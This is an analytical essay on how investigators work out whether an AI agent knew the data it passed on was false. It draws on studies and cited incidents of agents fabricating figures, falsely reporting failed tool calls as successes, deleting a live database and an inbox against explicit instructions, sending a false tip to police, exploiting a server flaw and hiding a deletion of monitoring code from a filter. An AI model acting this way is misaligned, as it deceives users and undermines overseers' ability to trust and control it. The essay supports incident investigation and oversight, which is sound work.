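# Did the AI agent know the data was false? How incidents are reconstructed

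## What is in doubt when an AI agent acts on false data, and why does it matter?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, calling tools and acting on their results. People use agents to query databases, write and run code, search the web and draft reports. Some of those reports contain false figures. A tool may have returned bad data, or the model may have made the figures up, since a language model produces a plausible number as readily as a true one. Whoever investigates the incident has to work out where the false data came from and whether the model registered that it was false.

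Apart from its training, a model's only source of information is its context. The context is all the text available to the model at a given step: the instructions, the earlier steps and the results of tools. To make a tool call, the model writes a short piece of structured text, such as a database query. The surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the context. Most current models also write out some reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act or answer. The transcript is the stored record of the whole run, including the context, chain of thought, tool calls, results and outputs.

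Two further features of agents make incidents harder to reconstruct. First, when a long task fills the context, the software replaces it with a summary so that the run can continue. This is called context compaction, and the model no longer has access to anything the summary omits. Second, instructions and data both reach the model as text, so an outsider can plant commands in a web page or a database field in the hope that the model will follow them. This attack is called prompt injection.

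### One false report, six explanations

In an invented example, a sales manager asks an agent for last quarter's order report. The agent has a tool that queries the company's order database. The manager receives a neat two-page report stating that the company took 412 orders in the quarter, but none of those orders ever existed.

At least six different histories could end in that report:

1. The tool returned invented rows and nothing in them gave this away. Perhaps it pointed at a copy of the database that developers had filled with realistic orders for testing.
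2. There were signs, and the model missed them. Every customer had an address at "example.com", say, and the chain of thought never mentions it.
3. The model noticed the signs and argued them away. It remarked that all 412 orders carried the same timestamp, and decided that someone must have imported them in one batch.
4. The model noticed the signs and passed the rows on anyway, without a word to the manager.
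5. The query failed. The model wrote placeholder rows so that it could get on with the layout of the report, and then reported them as real.
6. The model invented the rows without registering that it had done so.

In all six cases, the manager has received fabricated data, meaning data falsely presented as a record of something real, whoever made it. Only the first two involve a deceived model, meaning one that acted on false inputs without registering that they were false. The batch-import story may be a case of biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence selectively to favour what it is already doing. It may also be an honest but mistaken inference, because databases do contain batch imports.

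Verbs like "notice" and "know" usually describe people, so they need a definition when applied to a language model. A rough working definition is that a model noticed a sign that data was false if its processing treated the sign as a reason for doubt, whether or not it wrote the doubt down.

One item on the list, stand-in data from a tool, has already occurred in practice. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026), an account of AI agents in the earth sciences, describes a system whose early versions published synthetic climate averages and made-up lookup tables at high confidence, citing real datasets that the values did not come from.

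Agents that receive defective data often do nothing about it. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) deliberately broke tools in 2,100 runs of four agents and compared each final answer with the truth. Depending on the agent, between 6 and 26 per cent of runs ended in a wrong answer stated as fact. When a tool reported success but returned only part of the data, agents fabricated answers in 38.3 per cent of runs, the highest rate for any fault. In one case, a truncated read returned half the rows in a file, and the agent reported a total revenue "across all rows" of 32,000.00 when the true total was 48,750.

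Kaynar and colleagues use the term silent ingestion for the mechanism by which an agent accepts faulty data on first contact and builds on it. Their main evidence is that in 554 of the 609 runs where a tool returned partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the call at most once. This is good evidence that the agents did not act on any doubt, but weaker evidence that they had none, since a model that noticed the gap and carried on would make the same number of calls. A more telling result is that fabrication rose from 17.3 to 25.6 per cent when the researchers removed the chain of thought. This suggests that agents catch some bad data when they reason in writing, and that at least part of the problem is that they fail to examine signs of bad data.

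Sometimes a tool's reply plainly shows that its data is unusable. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) examined what a model told the user when every tool call returned something unusable. It counted a response as dishonest if the model asserted a value that the reply could not support, or invented a policy as an excuse for withholding one. When the reply carried an error status, the model under an ordinary working prompt was never dishonest. When the status was "ok" but the value read "[REDACTED]", the rate was 45.3 per cent. For a value corrupted into a string like "#Zx!!", it was 23.3 per cent. These figures come from one fairly old model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and rely on a judge model of the same family that the researchers checked by hand on only 30 items. The figures also cover only what the model said, not whether it noticed that the data was bad.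 The study distinguishes newly invented values from bad values repeated to the user, but a model could repeat a bad value either because it missed the sign or because it saw the sign and did not care.

Reasoning text can sometimes distinguish the two. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) describes tests in which 14 models received corrupted results from a web search, a code executor or a second language model. The models adopted the corrupted result 68.0 per cent of the time on average for web search, and more than a third of the time for each of the other tools. In some of their reasoning, the models questioned the result or stated the right answer. A model that did so and then adopted the false value had noticed the problem, and had either persuaded itself that the value was right or passed it on despite its doubts.

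An agent can also notice false data and answer correctly without reporting the problem. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, describes a test in which a manipulated code tool gave Claude Opus 4.6 the result 492. The model gave the correct answer, 491, which it had worked out itself, but did not mention the discrepancy, so a user would have had no way of learning that the tool was faulty.

Other failures are stated outright in the model's context, so the model could not have missed them. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) showed six models a tool call that had visibly failed and asked for a report. With no special instructions, 22.8 per cent of responses falsely claimed success; for Claude Sonnet 5 the figure was 34.0 per cent. Among the first three models tested, prompts that forced a choice between given answers produced false claims 85.0 per cent of the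 time, while neutral prompts produced almost none. The scenarios also differed between the two kinds of prompt, so pressure to choose an answer may not fully explain the gap. Still, a model that reports success despite a visible failure message looks much more like one that passes bad rows on than one that missed a sign.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a real case close to the placeholder story. An agent running the model minimax-m3 was combining the results of several feeding trials when a web tool returned a message that the tables it needed were unreadable images. The agent then wrote the missing numbers into its own code, with comments about reconstructing the means from an assumed baseline, and reported the results with effect sizes and p-values as if they had been measured. The case is not entirely clear-cut, because some of the inputs were genuine, the agent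 labelled the step a reconstruction, and at one point it had refused to fabricate data. But the main conclusion rested on numbers that did not come from any trial.

An agent can also invent data when no query has failed. *AgentAbstain* (2026) includes a case in which Gemini 3 Flash made up results without calling any tool, a pattern its annotators saw in no other model in their sample of cases. The earth-science system in *From FAIR to AWARE* once put an inland city "approximately 392 kilometres" from the nearest coast, though its data contained no such distance. The value was roughly right and evidently came from the model's training, but it looked exactly like the measured figures around it. Neither work settles whether a model registers that it is inventing in such cases.

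### What the output leaves open

The manager who reads "412 orders" is trusting several separate claims. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) distinguishes them in a similar case, where an agent reports three emails from Alice about a deadline: that the agent called the email service, that the service returned three results, and that the agent described them correctly. Each claim can be false even if the others are true. For the order report, a complete transcript would be enough to check the first two. The 412 rows came from outside the model if they appear in a result from the database tool, and from the model if the tool returned an error or was never called.

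That still leaves four explanations in which the rows came from the tool, and their transcripts might differ by a sentence of reasoning or not at all. Compaction, which replaces the agent's context with a summary, makes it even harder to establish what the agent knew. Suppose the agent wrote placeholder rows early in the run and labelled them as placeholders, but the summary kept the rows and dropped the label. When the agent later wrote the report, nothing in its context showed that the rows were false. Whether it knew therefore has one answer for when it openly fabricated the rows and another for when it wrote the report, misled by a summary of its own work.

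### The mirror case: real inputs, treated as fake

An agent can also mistake real data for test data. For example, an agent clearing test entries out of the order database finds 412 orders, decides from some oddity in the customer names that they are test data, and deletes them, but the orders are real. Nobody gave the agent false rows, but it still acted on a false belief, and it is again unclear whether it lacked evidence that the orders were real, overlooked it or explained it away.

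Something similar happened, with higher stakes, in the most closely studied incidents to date. In 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, reported that models being tested on their hacking skills had broken into the systems of three real organisations. According to the test prompt, the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open. The prompt was the one false input, and a great deal of true input from the network contradicted it. The models often went with the prompt. One even took the date, 2026, as a hint that its surroundings were simulated, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in admitting its Claude models reached out of test*. Anthropic first said the models had broken in because they believed the targets were part of the exercise, and revised that explanation some weeks later.

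An agent that mistakes invented orders for real ones produces a bad report. Mistaking real systems for a simulation is arguably more dangerous, because the agent may then do things it would otherwise refuse to do, reasoning that nobody can get hurt.

### How the remedy depends on the explanation

If the tool returned convincing invented rows, the data source needs to be repaired. *From FAIR to AWARE* describes a system that now bans synthetic stand-ins, so a tool that cannot reach its real source must return an explicit failure that names what is missing. Retraining the model would have achieved little, because the context contained almost no sign that the data was false.

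If the model missed signs that the data was false, the natural remedy is better checking, which can be simple to add. Sethi and colleagues added a short instruction that made the model write whether retrieval had succeeded or failed before it gave any answer, and dishonest responses fell from 14.10 to 0.87 per cent. Figures that a model produces from its own training need a different check, which traces each figure to a tool's output. The earth-science team adopted a check of this kind for references after finding that 7 of the 21 sources cited in one session had never appeared in any search result the agent had seen.

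A model that explains away warning signs, or passes on rows it has reason to doubt, presents a different problem, because it has already checked the data and the result didn't change what it did. Developers can retrain the model or restrict what the agent may do, for instance by letting it draft reports but not send them. Asking the model to explain itself more fully may not help. Anthropic found that one of its automated monitors, which reads the chain of thought for signs of reckless behaviour, would have missed the most serious intrusion because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated too.

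The explanation also determines whom to warn. A misdirected database connection concerns only one company, while a model that reports placeholders as results concerns everyone who uses it. A gap in widely used software would affect even more people. Sethi and colleagues examined the standard prompts of nine frameworks for building agents and found that none specifies what the model should do when a tool fails.

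Experimental evidence suggests that a remedy aimed at the wrong cause does not help. Kaynar and colleagues added a clause to the prompt telling agents to report unavailable data and never to fabricate a value. Fabrication fell from 15 to 6 per cent when the tool had refused access with an explicit error, but went from 38 to 40 per cent when the tool had silently returned only part of the data. An agent cannot report missing data if it has not noticed that any is missing. Their code-based checks of final answers also failed on silently incomplete data, because a total computed from half the rows agrees with the rows that the agent received.

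### A block that stops a confused agent and not a determined one

Researchers in model forensics, the investigation of why a model acted as it did, make this argument with a more serious example. Suppose an AI company catches its agent deleting the code that monitors the agent's actions. The agent may have been confused. For example, it may have been trying to speed up a slow program and mistaken the monitoring code for something unnecessary. A simple block would then be enough, such as a filter that holds any command matching a list of destructive patterns until a person approves it. But if the agent was trying to escape oversight, it might get around the filter, for example by hiding the deletion inside a harmless-looking script, and the company would need stronger and more expensive measures. The deletion looks the same in both cases, so the company has to find out why the agent acted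 before it can choose a sensible response.

Aditya and Gerson, who practised such investigations on open models, start from nearly the same situation, a coding agent that has put a bug into its own monitoring code. They stress that the inquiry must be able to rule out sabotage as well as establish it. This matters because a company that treats every blunder as sabotage will spend heavily on false alarms and soon ignore them, while one that mistakes sabotage for a blunder will install a filter and assume it is safe.

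The argument seems right in outline, but it separates confused agents from intentional ones too neatly. For the order report, the obvious block is a rule that rejects any report whose totals appear in no tool result. That would stop an agent that made up 412 orders without running a query. But an agent determined to deliver a number could write 412 rows to a file and have a tool count them, so that the total appeared in a tool result. An agent that innocently wrote placeholder rows might do the same. The agent that invented feeding-trial data computed its effect sizes in a script, so a similar check would probably have let them through without any attempt to evade it. An agent could also intend to deceive but lack the ability or persistence to get past even a crude filter.

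How useful it is to block an agent's action depends on whether the agent will look for a way around the block, and a single bad act doesn't show whether it will. Biased reasoning is an intermediate case, because the model isn't deliberately working against anyone but may still explain away the warning that the block was meant to give.

### Does anything matter besides behaviour?

A manager might object that what the model "knew" is at best a philosophical question. The report is false, customers and suppliers may already be relying on it, and someone has to do the same work to limit the damage whatever the answer is.

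The objection is correct for the first hours after an incident. Before trying to work out what the model believed, the company should withdraw the report, stop the agent and tell whoever has acted on the figures. Some lasting protections also work regardless of motive. Anthropic thinks that its intrusions would not have occurred if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, and cutting the connection works equally well whether a model is deceived or reckless. The status line that Sethi and colleagues devised also sharply reduced dishonest answers without anyone first establishing what the model had registered.

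The objection weakens when the company has to decide which other reports to recall, because that depends on the cause of the error, which the company can't identify from one false total. If the tool was pointing at a test database, the company should recall every report that drew on that database since the connection changed, whichever agent or person wrote it, and can leave the rest alone. If the model tends to pass on rows that it doubts, the company should recall the reports that model wrote, whichever database they drew on.

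The objection fails when we need to predict what an agent will do. Two agents can produce the same wrong number and still react differently to a change in circumstances. The honesty clause, for example, changed the behaviour of agents that faced an explicit refusal but not of agents with truncated data. Anthropic saw something similar when it reran parts of its incidents with altered evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked far less often when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Claude Mythos 5 mostly carried on when the researchers made it clearer that its surroundings were not simulated, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Both models had broken into real systems, so someone who had recorded only the break-ins would have expected the same warning to work equally well on both.

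The objector can reasonably reply that responses to altered evidence are behaviour too, so perhaps a company can just measure how often the agent goes wrong under many different conditions and never mention knowledge. But there are far too many conditions to test, and a hypothesis about what the model registered makes it manageable to choose among them. Testing that hypothesis is already an investigation of what the model knew. For example, if the model missed the "example.com" addresses, pointing them out should change the report. If it registered them and passed the rows on, pointing them out should change little, while a direct instruction to disclose doubts might change a lot.

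## In which known incidents was the data false, and is it known whether the model knew?

Kaynar and colleagues studied agents with broken tools, and they knew the truth about every run because they had broken the tools themselves. Investigators of real incidents usually have only one run, part of its record, and a statement from a company or a user about what the model was doing.

In several known incidents the model wrote the false data itself, which mostly rules out the explanations in which a tool gave it invented rows. The model may have written placeholder content and let it pass as real, invented something without registering that it had, or invented something in order to be believed. The order report example left out that last possibility. In other incidents nobody fabricated data, but the model seems to have acted on a mistaken view of its situation.

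### Replit's deleted database

Replit runs an online service where people describe the software they want and an agent writes it. In July 2025 the agent deleted a live database despite an explicit instruction to take no action. It also fabricated records and incorrectly claimed that the database could not be rolled back. This account comes from AI Investigations, a website of case files for people who investigate AI incidents.

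Whether the Replit agent lied when it said a rollback would not work depends on what it had already seen. If it never looked into how Replit stores old versions of a database, it stated a guess as fact, perhaps without registering that it was guessing. If a tool had returned a misleading error, the agent was deceived. It contradicted information it already had only if its context showed that a rollback would work. A complete transcript would probably settle this in a few minutes, since an investigator would only have to search the text before the claim for any mention of backups.

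The fabricated records are harder to judge, and much depends on when the agent wrote them. If it wrote them before the deletion, they might be innocent, unlabelled test data, since programmers and coding agents routinely fill empty tables with made-up customers to check that a page displays properly. Records written afterwards, in place of the lost ones, would look more like an attempt to hide the damage, although an agent might also add them just to get a broken application running again.

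A timestamped log of database changes would show the order of events, but only if the agent couldn't alter it. AI Investigations uses the Replit case as its main example of this problem because the agent had contaminated the evidence of its own actions. The site advises investigators to find out whether an agent could write to its own record. It had found no published investigation of the case when it last reviewed its files, in June 2026. What is publicly known therefore doesn't establish whether the agent lied or was confused.

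### An invented witness in Philadelphia

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a site where Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved killings. The tip was false, because there was no witness. The model wrote that it might have information about one of the cases and added, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". It named a street and asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant. The wording appears in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

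The model was working through an automated test at the time. Anthropic describes the task as "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", so the model had to think of something a visitor might do on a page and then do it. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

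The origin of the false content is unusually clear. The web page named the street but did not describe a suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The tip nevertheless claimed that a person matched the suspect's description. If the page was as Anthropic reports, the model made up the sighting rather than being misled by the page.

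Based on the transcript, Anthropic says Claude seemed to be creating example content and was not trying to deceive anyone, though further analysis may change its view. If this reading is right, the model presumably knew the sighting was invented, since example content is made up by design.

The reading leaves open whether the model also realized that the form was live and that a detective might act on the tip. If it treated the form as part of the exercise, it made the same kind of mistake as an agent that deletes 412 real orders because it takes them for test entries. If it realized that the police would receive the tip as a witness's statement and sent it anyway to complete the task, then it knowingly gave the police a false statement, even though it was creating example content and may not have meant to deceive anyone.

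Two details in the tip fit Anthropic's reading. The model asked the police to contact it but left the optional name and contact fields blank, which would be odd for a serious liar. This is weak evidence, because the instructions barred personal data and the model might have left the fields blank whatever its aim. The missing description is slightly better evidence. Someone constructing a careful lie would probably have described a person, whereas "matching the description" is a common phrase in tips, and a model producing a typical tip could easily write it without checking that the page had a description to match. Neither detail helps establish whether the model registered that real police officers would receive the tip.

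The transcript might help with that, especially the step where the model chose its task and any reasoning it wrote before it pressed the submit button. If the model wrote that the form was a good candidate for a sample submission, that would support the innocent reading, particularly if it had also described the site as a demonstration. It would be strong evidence against that reading if the model wrote that investigators would follow up the tip. If the model wrote nothing about this, the transcript alone would not be enough.

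Philadelphia police objected to Anthropic's conduct, stressing the seriousness of a system presenting invented information "as though it came from a person with knowledge of a homicide". They also called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident unacceptable. Neither objection conflicts with Anthropic's account of the model's intent, because a false tip can waste detectives' time whether or not the model realized it was sending one.

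The White House's new Super Intelligence Force, which oversees AI development and safety, went further and referred to "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems", as reported by Ghaffary in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. Fraud ordinarily involves knowing deception, so the statement, read strictly, contradicts Anthropic. But the phrase covers several incidents, and the statement gives no evidence about what the model knew in any of them. "Fraudulent" may just be an official's general term for misuse.

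Anthropic found the submission on 28 September, ten weeks after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, as the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports. That gives outsiders a second record of what the model submitted, which Anthropic does not control. If the site had deleted its spam every month, the delay would have left Anthropic's own files as the only evidence that the tip existed.

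Part of the delay may be due to the order in which Anthropic reviewed its records. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*, a Japanese news report, says the company began in July with hacking tests that were supposed to have no internet access, and only later widened the search to tests that use real websites. The report dates the notification to 8 October, after technical checks, which is a day later than the police do. FOX 29's *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder* mentions a meeting between the police and the company that day, which may explain the difference. The police have said they will review Anthropic's report and are working with the city's law department.

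We can learn little about the model from the low harm in this case. The model submitted the tip, but the police website's spam filter stopped it before it reached investigators. Officials have not explained why the filter caught it.

### Real forms and practice forms

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts several incidents, including the tip, into four categories. One is submitting a sensitive form on a real website when the model should not have. Two further cases belong here, and in both the doubt is more about how the model understood the situation than about any data it wrote.

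In one incident, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to fill in a form and stop before submitting it, but it submitted several times. Search Engine Journal relays the explanation that the model expected another confirmation page before anything went through. Many websites show such a page, so this could well be an honest error.

The explanation is harder to accept without more detail because there were "several" submissions. A website normally responds to a submission with a receipt or thank-you message, and the agent's software would have added that response to the model's context. If the model saw a receipt and then did the same thing on the same site, it had evidence against its expectation and either missed or disregarded it. The mistake is easier to understand if the submissions went to different sites or the first response was ambiguous. The tool results after each submission would show which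 happened.

In the other case, an unreleased research model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form but submitted the real one. The two press accounts differ somewhat on how this happened. Search Engine Journal reports that the practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident, while ITmedia reports that the model moved to the real application site after the practice form would not open. The model might have mistaken the real form for the practice one if it lost its copy and landed on a nearly identical page, but if it went looking for the real site because the practice copy was unavailable, it might have noticed the difference and continued anyway.

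Anthropic describes most of the behaviours in its report as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete the task as given. The label fits another case in the report well, in which Claude Mythos Preview met an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in a script on the same server, and used the flaw to run its calculations there. That is hard to explain as a mistake about which page was open. Applying the label to the government form assumes that the model knew the form was real. If it mistook the real form for the practice copy, it was not working around a restriction. The web addresses in the model's tool calls, together with its reasoning between the failed page and the submission, would probably show whether it made that mistake.

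Anthropic has cut off internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its safeguards and monitoring work. This doesn't show which account of the government form the company believes, and it doesn't settle the question for customers, whose agents still fill in live forms.

### The agent that published its own source

In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent had calculated an answer with code, needed an online source for it, and uploaded a file to the public internet to cite, without asking the user. *AI agents learn from ‘the best’* (Coutinho, 2026), an editorial in the Macau Daily Times, relays the incident from an Associated Press story. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026) describes six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour that OpenAI published along with a framework for tracking and disclosing such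 cases, and this incident appears to be one of them.

Coutinho points out that nothing in the account shows that the calculation was wrong, so the number may have been correct. If the agent falsified anything, it was the record of where the number came from. Readers take a citation to mean that someone other than the writer has said the same thing, but nobody else had.

Whether this amounts to fabricated data depends on what the agent told the user about the link. Researchers often cite calculations they have posted online, and no one objects as long as readers can tell whose work it is. The agent's answer would have been false if it presented the file as an outside source, even if the number was correct. It would have been honest if the agent said the file was its own working, although the agent should still have asked before publishing anything.

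The agent very likely knew where the file came from, because it had uploaded the file itself during the same run. The upload was probably still in its context when it wrote the citation, unless compaction had removed it. It is much less clear whether the agent recognized that its citation would mislead anyone. If its instructions said that every answer must include a web address, uploading a file would satisfy that rule literally, and a model could follow the rule without representing its purpose, which is to let the user check the answer against somebody else's work. Or the model might have recognized the purpose and decided to fake compliance.

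Coutinho writes that the machine "understood perfectly well" that validation now matters more than truth. He compares the trick with tobacco advertising and false-flag propaganda, though he grants that these were far graver. His account's only evidence that the machine understood is the sequence of actions, which would also be expected from a model following a badly written rule. Three records would considerably narrow the possible explanations: the exact instruction about sources, the agent's reasoning before the upload, and the sentence in which it presented the link.

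This agent would have passed a check of only whether a figure has a source, as would an agent that invents rows and then has a tool count them. A checker would also have to ask who created the source and when.

### The instruction that may have vanished

An agent's context can also be false because something is missing from it. In February 2026 an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source program for personal AI agents, deleted much of the inbox of a director of alignment at Meta. Its instructions included an explicit "don't action" constraint, and it ignored commands to stop. The usual explanation is that context compaction dropped the constraint from the agent's summary, and the agent kept working without it.

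If that is right, the agent was in roughly the same position as one that wrote placeholder rows and later lost the label. But AI Investigations notes that this explanation is the operator's reconstruction and nobody else has examined it. The explanation also seems incomplete, because compaction could explain why the agent forgot an early instruction but not why it kept deleting after being told to stop. Those commands presumably came during the deletion, so a summary of earlier text would not have removed them. The software may not have passed new messages to the model until it had finished a batch of work, or the model may have received them and carried on.

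The compaction summary would show whether the constraint survived, and a log of when each message entered the context would show whether the model received the order to stop. Without the summary, the compaction explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

### Verdicts on intent without the transcripts

Outsiders can't check most of these explanations. AI Investigations reports that nobody conducted or published a formal investigation in any of its three cases. In the third, an agent published a personal attack on a volunteer maintainer of the software library Matplotlib after he rejected its contribution. No one has reliably identified who was running the agent, so outsiders don't know whom to ask for the transcript.

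Unlike in the other cases, Anthropic has the transcripts, has studied them, and has published what it thinks they mean. That is much better than publishing nothing. But it has apparently not released the Philadelphia transcript, so readers have only the text of the tip, a description of the instructions, and the company's account of the rest. Anthropic has an obvious interest in concluding that its model was producing example content. This doesn't make the conclusion wrong, and the details of the tip mildly support it, but it is a reason to want the transcript released.

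Anthropic's report leaves out the names of the affected organisations and some details of each case, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These reasons are persuasive for the university server, where a full transcript would amount to instructions for breaking in. They are much less persuasive for the tip, because the police named themselves and their website on the same day as the report, and the model exploited no weakness by filling in a form that is open to anyone. The street name might identify a victim's case, but Anthropic could remove it.

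Anthropic has previously released the transcript of a far more serious incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real organisation's systems, so that others could build on its analysis. Readers can check the company's account of that intrusion against the passage where the model weighs whether its target is real, but they have nothing comparable for checking whether Claude Haiku 4.5 was only producing example content.

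## What would count as a model knowing that its data was false?

Even with a full transcript of the Philadelphia run, readers could settle little unless they agreed on what to look for. Someone who claims that a model "knew" its data was false might mean that it could have worked this out, that it did, that this affected its actions, or that it said the data was false. Any one of these can be true while others are false, so each needs its own test.

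### Four tests

Suppose that the 412 invented rows in the order example came from the database tool and carried both warning signs, the "example.com" addresses and the identical timestamps. An investigator could test for four things:

- Recognition: can a fresh copy of the model tell from the evidence alone that the rows are false?
- Registration: did this run represent the rows as false when the agent wrote the report?
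- Use: does the report change when the evidence changes, for example when the customers have ordinary addresses and the timestamps vary?
- Report: does the model say that the rows are false, whether in its chain of thought, to the manager or to an investigator afterwards?

Registration is closest to what people ordinarily mean by knowing. A model registers that the rows are false if it has an internal state that depends on whether they seem false and that can influence what the model does next. Investigators can't observe this directly, so they have to infer it from the other tests and from the model's activations.

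### What a fresh copy can and cannot show

The easiest test is to ask a fresh copy of the model whether the data is fake. If it immediately picks out the "example.com" addresses, the data contained enough evidence and the model can recognize it. But this doesn't show that the agent noticed the addresses, because the investigator asked the copy to look for fakes, while the agent was told to write a report.

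Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, ran into this problem with MASK, a set of scenarios for measuring whether models are honest. They asked several Google models whether the scenarios looked like prompts from real use, and the larger, newer models mostly found them unconvincing. But a model may not consider realism until someone asks, and the researchers call their question "a significant nudge". They then asked Gemini 2.5 Pro a less leading question, what job the prompt's author probably had, and a very common answer was AI safety researcher. This suggests the signs of artificiality are easy to see, but it doesn't establish that a model noticed them while working on the task inside the scenario.

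A failed recognition test is also inconclusive. If a query failed and the agent wrote lifelike placeholder rows, a fresh copy shown only those rows might find nothing wrong with them, although the agent had the error message and its own placeholder code in its context. A fairer test gives the copy the same context. Even then, if a copy judged that the targets in Anthropic's intrusions were real, an investigator couldn't conclude that the attacking model had represented them as real.

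### How the other tests come apart

A model can apparently represent something internally without reporting it. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes, small classifiers that read one property from a model's activations, could usually recover the right answer even when the model gave a wrong one. An order agent might likewise represent the rows as fake while reporting them as real.

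However, a probe may extract information that the model itself does not use. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, compare this to a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The forecaster can predict prices well by reversing the uncle's tips, but the uncle neither believes those predictions nor invests on them. Similarly, the text "example.com" must leave some trace in an agent's activations, and a probe could learn to use that trace to tell test rows from real ones even if the agent never treated the text as a reason for doubt.

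A model may mention information that doesn't affect its actions, or rely on information more than its stated reasons suggest. Aditya and Gerson asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve a company's email to investors. The model's files included a legal review showing that the main client used the company's product to surveil an ethnic minority in Myanmar. In a small share of runs, the model remarked that it might be in a test. It disclosed the problem, refused the task or complied at nearly the same rates in those runs as in the others, so the remark seems to have made no difference. Removing the ethically troubling content cut disclosure from 65 to 35 per cent, the largest effect of any single change, though ethics was not the motive the model cited most often.

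A model can register that its data is false and still act the same way. In one run, Kimi K2.5 reasoned that the right response would be the same even in a test. Similarly, an order agent told to count every row, real or fake, would write "412" whether or not it believed the rows were fake. The use test is informative only if false rows should change how the model does the task.

A changed action can also mislead. A model might have learned in training to attach a warning to any table containing "example.com", without representing the table as false. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may simply have learned that whining opens the door. That explanation becomes more likely if it keeps whining at an obviously sceptical owner. A similar test for the order agent would be to keep the addresses but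 tell it that the company masks them for privacy. The addresses would then be little evidence that the data was false, and an agent that still added its warning would probably be reacting to the text alone.

Finally, a model can mislead someone without saying anything false. Berger (2026) showed in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* that some models do this reliably, which is a problem for detectors that look only for false statements. For example, the sentence "The database returned 412 orders" would be true in the manager's report but would leave the manager just as badly informed.

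### Between knowing and being deceived

An agent can be somewhere between fully aware that its data is false and completely deceived. The table lists five conditions the order agent might have been in and, for each, a rerun that would help identify it.

| Condition | How the run treats the rows | What a rerun might show |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing | As false | Pointing out the addresses changes nothing |
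| Suspecting | As possibly false | Firm proof changes the report, where a hint did not |
| Deliberately not checking | As possibly false, with a check available that might confirm it | The agent runs the check once a bad result would no longer spoil the task |
| Biased reasoning | As real, after a one-sided look at the evidence | The agent takes the same oddity more seriously when rejecting the rows would help it finish |
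| Being deceived | As real, without any doubt | Pointing out the addresses changes the report |

None of these results is decisive alone. An agent that knew the data was false might correct its report once someone points out the addresses, because it can no longer expect to get away with the deception. An honest but stubborn agent might dismiss the addresses. Biased reasoning, as in the batch-import story, is particularly hard to distinguish from an honest mistake. A double standard reveals bias, so one chain of thought will rarely be enough to establish it.

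Criminal law makes similar distinctions. Under the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for US states, people know of a circumstance if they are aware that it exists. They are reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk that it exists. An agent that writes "these may be test rows" and sends the report anyway looks reckless.

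Wilful blindness describes people who avoid confirming what they suspect. The US Supreme Court borrowed the doctrine for a patent case, *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), and required both a belief that the fact was highly probable and deliberate steps to avoid learning it. An agent that skipped a check only because nobody had asked for one would not meet that standard.

Biased reasoning fits this scheme badly. Someone who has sincerely argued away a doubt is no longer consciously disregarding a risk, so they are at most negligent, meaning they should have been aware of it. The recognition test is also better evidence of negligence than of knowledge, because a fresh copy spotting the fake addresses suggests that the agent should have spotted them, not that it did.

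The comparison with law fails mainly because a model's motives are harder to infer than a person's. Jurors know roughly what people want, so they can guess why a defendant left an incriminating envelope unopened. Smith and colleagues observe that an agent's beliefs, desires and actions are linked, so anyone who knows two of them can often infer the third. We can reasonably guess that an animal wants food and safety, but a language model's desires are as uncertain as its beliefs. An agent may skip a check to avoid an unwelcome answer, or because the reports it learned from seldom included such checks.

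The law also assumes that the person who had the suspicion is the person who later acted. Compaction can undermine this assumption, as with the placeholder rows that lost their label. Legal grades also measure blame, whereas an investigator wants to choose a remedy. A reckless agent may need much the same restrictions as a knowing one.

### Is there a belief to find?

All of this assumes that a model can represent its data as false. Some critics argue that language models have no beliefs because they only predict the next word. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet humans track the truth in many areas because it helps them do that. Tracking the truth might similarly help a model predict text, though Levinstein and Herrmann consider whether it does an empirical question.

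The reply seems right, and it applies to the order report. Sample records and genuine ones tend to appear in different contexts, so a model that distinguished them would probably predict text better. This is a reason to expect that models can make the distinction, but it doesn't show that a particular agent made it while adding up orders.

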